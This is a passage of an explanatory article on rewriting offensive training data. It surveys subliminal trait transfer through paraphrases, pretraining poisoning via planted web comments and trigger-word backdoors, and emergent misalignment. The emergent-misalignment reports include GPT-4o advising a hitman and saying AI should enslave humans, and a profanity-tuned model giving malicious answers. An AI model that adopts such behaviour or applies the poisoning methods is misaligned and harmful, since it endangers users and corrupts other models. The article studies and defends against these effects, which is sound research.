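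## What does the rewriting model add of its own?

A rewriting model affects which claims are presented as facts, uses some phrases more than others and can make planted propaganda read like an encyclopaedia. In some experiments, models acquired a preference from paraphrases even though strict filters detected no sign of it in the text. This transfer is most reliable when the rewriter and the new model start from the same base model, so it is a bigger concern for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

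### How a trait can pass through unrelated text

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model, the teacher, to another, the student, through text unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies also passed to the student through data that looked benign. The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model.

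A rewriter has less freedom than a model that makes up numbers, because the original text fixes the meaning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a preference can still pass from a teacher model to a student model. Both were GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote three sets of 1,000 sentences. One set avoided animals (for example, "The software update greatly improved system performance"), one was hostile to dolphins, and one was hostile to eagles.

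The teacher was instructed to love a particular animal and to "imbue" its answers with that love. It was then told to paraphrase each sentence faithfully and that its own views were irrelevant. As a control, a teacher without the instruction about the animal paraphrased the same sentences.

The filters were much stricter than those of any detoxification pipeline described so far. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything at 0.95 or below. They also removed refusals and comments about the task. For the sentences that avoided animals, they removed any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal, such as "ocean" or "swim" for dolphins. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only about 1% to 2% of the paraphrases the first had accepted.

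Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases for ten epochs. It then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. The table shows how much more often it named the animal than a student of the neutral teacher did.

| Animal | Sentences that avoid animals | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
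| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

Training on thousands of sentences attacking dolphins therefore increased the student's preference for dolphins when the teacher had been instructed to love them. Frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the increase. Students of the neutral teacher were trained on the same attacks and named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model, a difference that could be chance.

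Some paraphrases openly favoured the animal. One sentence proposed "reallocating dolphin budgets", which the teacher turned into "redirecting funds towards dolphins". But Gisler and colleagues found only seven (0.3%) softened or reversed sentences among the dolphin paraphrases they checked. At that rate, about 30 of the 10,000 training examples would contain such errors. These errors also can't explain why sentences about software and microscopes worked just as well.

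The results are strong for dolphins and eagles but weak for the other three animals. With five animals, a common correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the wolf result (p = 0.026) doesn't meet it. The p-values come from differences between the 50 questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the student again.

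The experiment is a poor model of detoxification for two reasons. Its rewriter was instructed to put its love of something into its answers, and an ordinary rewriter is not. Each training example also included the original sentence and the paraphrasing instruction along with the paraphrase, whereas a rewritten corpus contains only the rewrites.

### A single direction inside the model

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the paraphrase experiment with another model and found a mechanism. Their teacher and student were both Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the animal was the tiger, and the text came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

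Their explanation uses steering, the technique that reduced toxicity in the 4chan experiments. If h(x) is the list of numbers inside the model when it processes a prompt x, the effect of an instruction to love tigers is roughly a fixed shift:

v_teacher = average over x of [h(x with the instruction) − h(x without it)]

Training shifts the student in a similar way:

v_student = average over x of [h_after training(x) − h_before training(x)]

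In the researchers' main experiments, which used number sequences, the two shifts pointed in similar directions. When they cancelled v_teacher but kept the instruction, nearly all the transfer disappeared. When they dropped the instruction and added v_teacher, the preference still transferred. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of its new preference. Similar tests on the tiger paraphrases also suggested that a single vector was responsible.

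This explains how innocuous text can carry a preference. The shift makes the teacher more likely to mention tigers, but it also changes many small, unrelated choices, such as whether to write "rapidly" or "quickly" (an invented example). A filter removes the mentions of tigers but leaves those choices. The easiest way for the student to imitate them is to learn the same shift, which includes the preference for tigers.

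It also explains why the base model matters. In a different model, a shift towards tigers would change different small choices. Blank and colleagues took vectors from two open models, Qwen and Olmo, and checked whether each vector helped its own model predict text from a steered teacher. The vectors helped reliably when the text came from the same model, but Olmo's vectors made Olmo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

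The way of training matters too. The transfer appeared with low-rank training, which leaves a model's weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + c · BA

If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000, so training adjusts only 64,000 numbers. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, none of the three models they tried acquired the preference.

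### Would this happen in a rewritten corpus?

This effect probably doesn't occur in the same form in pretraining, because a new model starts from random parameters, and so shares no base with the rewriter, and pretraining adjusts every parameter. Maini and colleagues used Llama to prepare text for a model they trained from scratch, as did Trhlik and colleagues. If Llama's biases did limit the fall in stereotyping in the BabyLM comparison, as Trhlik and colleagues suggest, they more likely did so through wording that a reader could find. Shao and colleagues used Qwen to rewrite text for GPT-2, Llama, OPT and Falcon, so their rewriter also had a different base from the models they trained.

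The danger is greater when a company uses one version of a model to rewrite fine-tuning data for another version. If the first version has learned an unwanted behavior, its rewrites could pass it on to the second.

The rule about shared bases has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites evidence that traits, including attitudes to political figures, can pass between different models when the teacher's text answers a broad range of questions. However, Gisler and colleagues point out that hints of the trait had survived the filters in that work. Any student model can learn from readable hints, and a rewritten corpus covers a very broad range of subjects.

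The obvious safeguard, checking the meaning of each rewrite, failed. Using several rewriting models is more promising. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) found that combining data from several teacher models mostly suppressed the transfer, as did paraphrasing the prompts. A developer could assign each offensive text at random to one of several rewriters of similar size without using more compute. The result on prompts also suggests that training on rewrites without their prompts would weaken the transfer.

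Hu and colleagues tested a method called SALVE that tries to recover the teacher's secret instruction from its output. If the teacher wrote with instruction s*, the average loss of the same model with some other instruction s is

L(s) = constant + average over x of KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

The second term is zero when s = s*, so the true instruction predicts the data best. SALVE first finds a list of numbers that works well in place of an instruction, then has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. On number sequences, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best rival method.

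SALVE suits a developer who receives a corpus that someone else has rewritten, but it is less useful for finding a rewriter's built-in biases. If a bias is in the model's parameters instead of its instructions, the same model already predicts the biased text well, and there is no secret instruction to find. Gisler and colleagues recommend testing the rewriter for unwanted traits and recording which model produced each text, but they did not test either measure.

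### The rewriter as judge of truth

GDR's prompt gives top priority to preserving the facts that Gemini has listed as true, so how likely a claim is to be kept may depend on whether Gemini labels it as true.

This selection can be uneven. In one published exchange, a 4chan user writes that California has great weather, has legalised marijuana and restricted guns, and is "mind bogglingly expensive". The quiz questions that Jiang and colleagues print for this message cover everything except the cost, even though the prompt's first example of a fact is that New York is an expensive place to live. The paper doesn't print the civil version of the message, which may still mention the cost.

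The rewriter may replace recent facts with outdated ones, which is worse than leaving them out. Suppose a resident writes in an angry post that a bridge has reopened, but the rewriter's training data ended while it was closed. The rewriter may "correct" the post to say that the bridge is closed.

An average can hide the loss of unfamiliar facts. Suppose a corpus contains 900 claims that are familiar to the rewriting model and 100 that are new to it, and rewriting preserves 95% of the familiar claims but only 70% of the new ones. The overall survival rate is 92.5%, which looks good even though 30% of the new information is lost.

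A simple remedy would be to stop having the rewriting model judge which claims are true. The prompt could require it to keep every claim and name whoever made it, and a separate program with access to reference works could label the doubtful claims. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a prompt, but they could compare it with theirs on the same 4chan messages.

### When neutral wording takes a side

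Rewriting also requires choosing neutral words, and people disagree about which political words are neutral. Three changes in the published 4chan rewrites involve this choice and go beyond removing insults.

| Original | Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "the people wanted brexit" | "People voted for Brexit" | A claim about the will of the nation becomes a fact about a vote |
| National identity will "be destroyed" | A "potential impact on national identity" | Destruction becomes a possible effect of any kind |
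| "restricting gun ownership" | "gun control regulations" | A complaint about lost freedom becomes the name of a policy |

None of the three original phrases is abusive, so Gemini could have left them unchanged. Every change makes a right-wing complaint sound milder, but this is weak evidence of a left-wing slant. The complaints in these exchanges come mainly from the right, so a rewriter that softened all strong opinions equally would produce the same table.

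Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing pairs of insulting posts with the same structure, for example one accusing the left of ruining the schools and the other accusing the right. If the rewriter preserves a share c_L of the accusations against the left and c_R of those against the right, its slant is c_R − c_L, which is 0 if it softens both equally. With 500 pairs and about 80% of accusations surviving, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a slant of more than 5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

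The same test would work for cultural slant, with pairs of posts about different religions or countries. It is worth running before a large rewriting job because a rewriter that always chooses "gun control" over "gun restrictions", or the reverse, could spread that choice across millions of pages, whereas one forum user's choice matters little.

### How varied the rewritten text is

GDR's rewrites were about as varied as the original 4chan messages and much more varied than conversations that Gemini invented. The measure of shared two-word sequences behind this comparison is called ROUGE-2. If P is the shared fraction of one text's sequences and R the shared fraction of the other's, the score is

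F = 2PR / (P + R)

Jiang and colleagues averaged this score over pairs from a sample of 10,000 texts, and the rewrites scored only 0.0001 higher than the originals. The results were similar with embeddings. The rewrites were further apart on average than the invented conversations (1.1 against 0.99), and the invented conversations formed a separate group with several dense clumps on a map of the embeddings.

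The average can miss a stock phrase, though. Suppose that every text has 20 two-word sequences and that a share s of the rewrites contains "I understand your concern", which accounts for three of the 20. Two rewrites that both contain the phrase score at least 3/20, or 0.15. A random pair of rewrites both contain it with probability s², so the phrase adds about 0.15s² to the average. For s = 2.6%, that is 0.0001, which equals the difference between the rewrites and the originals. Gemini could therefore have put the phrase into 2,600 of the 100,000 exchanges without a visible effect on the score. Listing the most common four-word phrases in the rewrites would reveal it.

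The text from HSPD, the pipeline that ranks many candidates, lost some vocabulary, but its phrases became more varied. The table gives the number of distinct items divided by the total.

| Items counted | Original hate speech | HSPD rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.0513 | 0.0453 |
| Two-word sequences | 0.3800 | 0.3890 |
| Three-word sequences | 0.7237 | 0.7415 |

Shao and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign of richer sentence structure. Another possible reason is that hate speech is repetitive, so breaking up its set phrases increases variety even if the rewriter's own sentences are plain.

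Although the training text was varied, the models' continuations became much more alike after fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can make output "template-like". The cause may be fine-tuning on text that a model wrote, rather than rewriting specifically. UniDetox, which trains on artificial text, reduced the variety of LLaMA2's output almost as much as HSPD did.

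The best-tested way to preserve variety is to base each text on a real original, as GDR already does. Using several rewriting models might also help, because they are unlikely to overuse exactly the same phrases.

### Planted claims

Some of the claims in a corpus are there because someone wants models to repeat them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments under ordinary web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. When they simulated planting comments there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the later filters. An attempt on a random page therefore succeeds with probability

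0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. This is low, but automated posting is cheap. The filters don't check truth either. One simulated comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and it passed.

They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the surviving pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time, and tested four kinds of planted text.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share surviving |
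|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer with a secret trigger word | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore defends well against attacks that depend on exact strings but poorly against ordinary propaganda, because a rewriter that preserves meaning also preserves planted meaning. The harmful answers survived 70% of the time, even though their triggers rarely did.

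Graf and colleagues trained models on corpora containing planted claims in their original wording. When the claims made up 0.001% of the tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the promoted company or product in 63.7% of test questions, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions removed most of the effect, reducing the rates to 53.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

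These rewrites were meant to improve quality, and a detoxification prompt might keep more or fewer of the claims. If a pipeline rewrites only offensive text, a polite advertisement passes through unchanged. A toxicity filter would delete an insulting one, such as "Only a moron would fly Airbus", but a rewriter might turn it into "Boeing aircraft are the better choice". The attacker would then have a cleaner version of the claim than the one he posted. If the rewriter uses an encyclopaedic style, the sentence would also no longer look like a comment.

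Graf and colleagues propose several defences but do not test them. Developers could separate comments from the main text of a page before filtering, distrust pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare snapshots of a page over time to find text that others have added. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. Separating comments would be especially useful for a rewriting pipeline, because the rewriter could then attribute each comment to a commenter instead of blending it into the article.

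## What changes when the offensive text is fine-tuning data?

Fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer, so a few hundred rude answers can change how it responds to every user. Those answers are worth rewriting or removing even if they are correct. Rude questions should usually stay, because the model has to learn how to respond to them. It is less certain that swearing alone makes a model harmful, since the main experiment on this found some malicious answers but many more that were only coarse.

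### Rude questions and rude answers

When a developer fine-tunes a model on pairs of prompts and answers, the software usually computes the loss on the answer alone. The model takes the prompt into account but isn't trained to write it, as with the toxic tokens in a masked loss. An insult in the prompt therefore gives the model practice in responding to hostile users, whereas an insult in the answer trains it to be hostile.

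Suppose a user asks, "Why is the bridge shut, you useless machine?" The answer "The deck rusted through" is a good example of staying calm. "The deck rusted through, moron" is just as accurate but trains the model to insult people. A toxicity filter that scores the whole exchange might delete both exchanges.

The tone of the answers in fine-tuning data carries over to the model's output. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes models that write replies to toxic messages. After a model was fine-tuned on a collection of such replies, 0.8% of its output was toxic. Further fine-tuning on Reddit comments raised this to 13.3%.

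### Training a model to swear

A bigger worry is that training on one kind of bad answer could cause other kinds of bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0% before fine-tuning. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

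A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, tested whether tone can have the same effect. The experimenter made the data by running detoxification in reverse:

1. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, wrote about topics drawn at random from the titles of Wikipedia articles.
2. A second model added frequent swearing, with instructions to keep the facts and the advice.
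3. Two models checked each result and rejected any that insulted the reader, disparaged a culture or added speculation.

About 2,000 profane answers passed both checks. The experimenter fine-tuned one copy of Llama on them and another on the civil originals. The experimenter then asked each copy the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used.

The profane model gave some malicious answers. When offered one wish, its wish was for the user to track down a woman who had left, whatever it took. But most of its odd answers were milder. It insulted a bored user and then offered to help. It often proposed left-wing policies, such as a global minimum wage, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The experimenter concluded that it answered like a person who swears a lot, whereas the models trained on insecure code seemed "cartoonishly evil".

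This comparison is the closest available test of what civil rewriting would achieve in fine-tuning, because the two sets of answers were meant to differ only in tone. But it isn't quite fair, because Llama wrote the civil answers itself. Training on them probably changed it very little, whereas the profane answers came from another model and were very unlike anything Llama would normally write. For a better control, the other model could have rewritten the answers in a different but civil style.

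### How much of the result came from the grader?

A language model graded the answers from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned), and it was biased against swearing. For example, it gave a 10 to a cheerful, profane description of the Svalbard seed vault, written in answer to the bored user.

The experimenter switched to another grading model and told it to judge substance rather than tone and not to count profanity as misalignment. This reduced the bias, but answers that were gruff or sassy as well as profane still lost marks unfairly. The experimenter then read the 75 lowest-scoring answers.

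| Verdict after reading | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly malicious | 10 | 13% |
| Selfish but not malicious | 2 | 3% |
| Neither | 63 | 84% |

The grader's bias therefore explains most of the very low scores, but not the 10 malicious answers, since the control model gave none. If both models gave the same number of answers, all 10 would come from the profane model by chance only about once in 1,000 times. This is decent evidence of a real effect, but the experiment used one small model and apparently one training run per dataset. The experimenter also knew which model had written each answer, and only family members spot-checked the verdicts, looking at 10. The post doesn't give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate how often the model gave malicious ones.

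Some of the remaining bias may come from the grading prompt. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise grading prompts with leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful". The revised prompt in the profanity experiment kept that sentence. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists tone as a known bias of such graders, which may mistake politeness for quality.

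Harmless but odd training data can also raise the measured rate of misalignment. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another forum post, describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct answers that all mentioned excrement, such as advice to buy a litter box for a new cat. The model gave harmful answers more often than one trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. Gupta and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.1 and classed 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned. The figure for the same answers ranged from 3.2% to 7.2% depending on the grading model, how they read off its score and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

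Part of the effect of profanity could therefore come from training on any unusual text. The loss on the excrement answers started at about 6, compared with 3 for the ordinary ones, so fine-tuning had to change the model more. But strangeness alone doesn't seem to explain the full effect, because a commenter who rewrote the same answers in mystical language found less misalignment, even though the loss started at about 7.

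Scoring rudeness separately from other faults would help. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this, with one rubric for abusive content and others for seven behaviours such as deception and dangerous advice. If a profane model scored badly only on abusive content, rewriting its training text in civil language would just make it more polite, but if it also scored badly on the other behaviours, the rewriting would be a safety measure.

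### Learning a character from its answers

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning changes which character, or persona, the model imitates. A commenter on the excrement experiment describes this as a kind of Bayesian updating. Suppose the model is a mixture of personas k, each with a weight w_k. After training on an answer y to a prompt x, the new weights are roughly

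w_k(new) ∝ w_k × p_k(y | x)

Suppose a foul-mouthed persona starts with a weight of 0.001 and a polite assistant has the rest. If the foul-mouthed persona is 10 times as likely to give each profane answer, three such answers make the weights about equal. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the example shows how fine-tuning on profanity can also change a model's opinions and how it treats people, because the persona that gains weight has those traits too.

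Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and in ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result for a small set of directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

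The profanity results fit this account, since different training answers suggest different characters. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably malicious, while someone who swears while explaining a seed vault is probably just coarse. Correct advice in an ordinary tone caused no misalignment in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, but if the profanity finding holds up, correctness alone doesn't make an answer safe to train on.

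The account isn't settled. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned, which would be odd if they had taken on a single villainous character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

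The form of the text also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written documents and on questions and answers generated from the same content. Only the questions and answers reliably caused emergent misalignment. An abusive web page may therefore do less harm in training than the same abuse in the assistant's own answers.

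Fine-tuning answers need cleaning even if the pretraining data is already clean. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining data, one of them trained on filtered text, all became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. The damage is easy to undo, though. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code brought a model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment.

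### Replacing bad answers: canned replies

Developers were rewriting bad answers before anyone had described emergent misalignment. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) compared two ways to clean a chatbot's training conversations. The first deleted every example in which a classifier flagged the last message or the reply. The second kept the message and replaced the reply with a change of subject. In one example, a user calls someone ugly and the original reply is "So are you!" The new reply suggests talking about paddleboarding, a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones.

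The researchers expected that deleting offensive text from the fine-tuning data would leave a chatbot unprepared for abuse. Chatbots of the time often copied their input, so one trained without examples of good responses to insults might repeat the insult. The model trained on replacement replies was safer than the other chatbots they tested and about as engaging.

However, a canned reply keeps nothing from the original answer. The procedure also replaced good answers if the user's message was offensive, so the calm reply about the bridge would have been replaced with an invitation to go paddleboarding. Chatbots trained this way can change the subject even when nothing is wrong. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes an attempt to fix this by varying the canned replies and training the model not to give them after harmless messages.

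### Replacing bad answers: critique and revision

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question. They had a model revise its own answers by following a short list of written principles, the constitution:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that people wrote to provoke harmful output.
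2. The software adds a request to identify what is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in the answer, and the model writes a critique.
3. The software adds a request to rewrite the answer without those faults, and the model writes a revision.
4. The software repeats the critique and the revision several times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
5. The developers pair the original prompt with the last revision and fine-tune a pretrained model on these pairs.

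In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then critiques its answer, noting that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and revises it to advise against hacking for those reasons. Each further round of critique and revision made answers less harmful, and revising after a critique worked better than revising without one. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developers used its choices for reinforcement learning.

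The prompt stays as the user wrote it, which is right for fine-tuning. However, the revision keeps none of the original answer, and the revision request includes no instruction to preserve facts. That suits a harmful answer, but when an answer is rude and correct, the critique should list the insults, and the revision should remove them and keep every claim.

Later methods make smaller changes or rewrite other kinds of text. GDR and HSPD rewrite online posts and fine-tune models on the results. *TAME* (2026) leaves the answers as they are but identifies and masks the tokens that carry the harmful signal. It argues that a flawed answer teaches a manner, such as how confidently to state things, as well as its content.

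### 300 rude answers in a set of 10,000

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers, of which 300 are correct but rude.

| Option | Answers left | What the model learns from the 300 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 10,000 | The content and the rudeness | Rudeness may spread to other answers |
| Delete them | 9,700 | Nothing | Loses the content and the prompts |
| Use canned replies | 10,000 | To change the subject | Evades reasonable questions |
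| Rewrite them | 10,000 | The content, in a civil tone | Some answers may change meaning |
| Ask for rudeness in the prompt | 10,000 | The content, and to be rude on request | Untested for profanity |

The last option borrows from a control by Betley and colleagues. When the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, such as for teaching, training on it did not cause broad misalignment. A prompt that asks for an answer in the style of a drill sergeant might likewise account for the swearing, so that the model doesn't learn to swear by default.

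Nobody has established whether a model's general behaviour changes when 3% of the answers in its fine-tuning data are rude. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of incorrect answers depended on their share of the data, but the threshold may be different for rude answers.

Deleting the 300 rude answers does more harm if they are concentrated in one subject. If one blunt expert wrote 300 of the set's 400 answers about plumbing, deletion removes three-quarters of the fine-tuning examples on that subject. If the rude answers mostly follow rude questions, deletion also removes many of the examples that show the model how to respond to hostile users.

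Rewriting is more attractive for fine-tuning than for pretraining because people can check every rewrite. If a rewriter keeps the meaning 92.5% of the time, as BART did in the ParaDetox test, about 23 of the 300 answers will be wrong or incomplete. At two minutes each, one person can compare all 300 with the originals in 10 hours. Using a rewriter with a different base model from the model being fine-tuned also reduces the risk of subliminal learning. With these precautions, rewriting is the better choice unless the rude answers duplicate civil ones.

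It is also safer to rewrite the rude answers before grading them. Many developers have a model grade their answers and then discard the worst. With a grader that gives a friendly description of a seed vault 10 out of 100, this step will discard most of the 300 answers before anyone can rewrite them.
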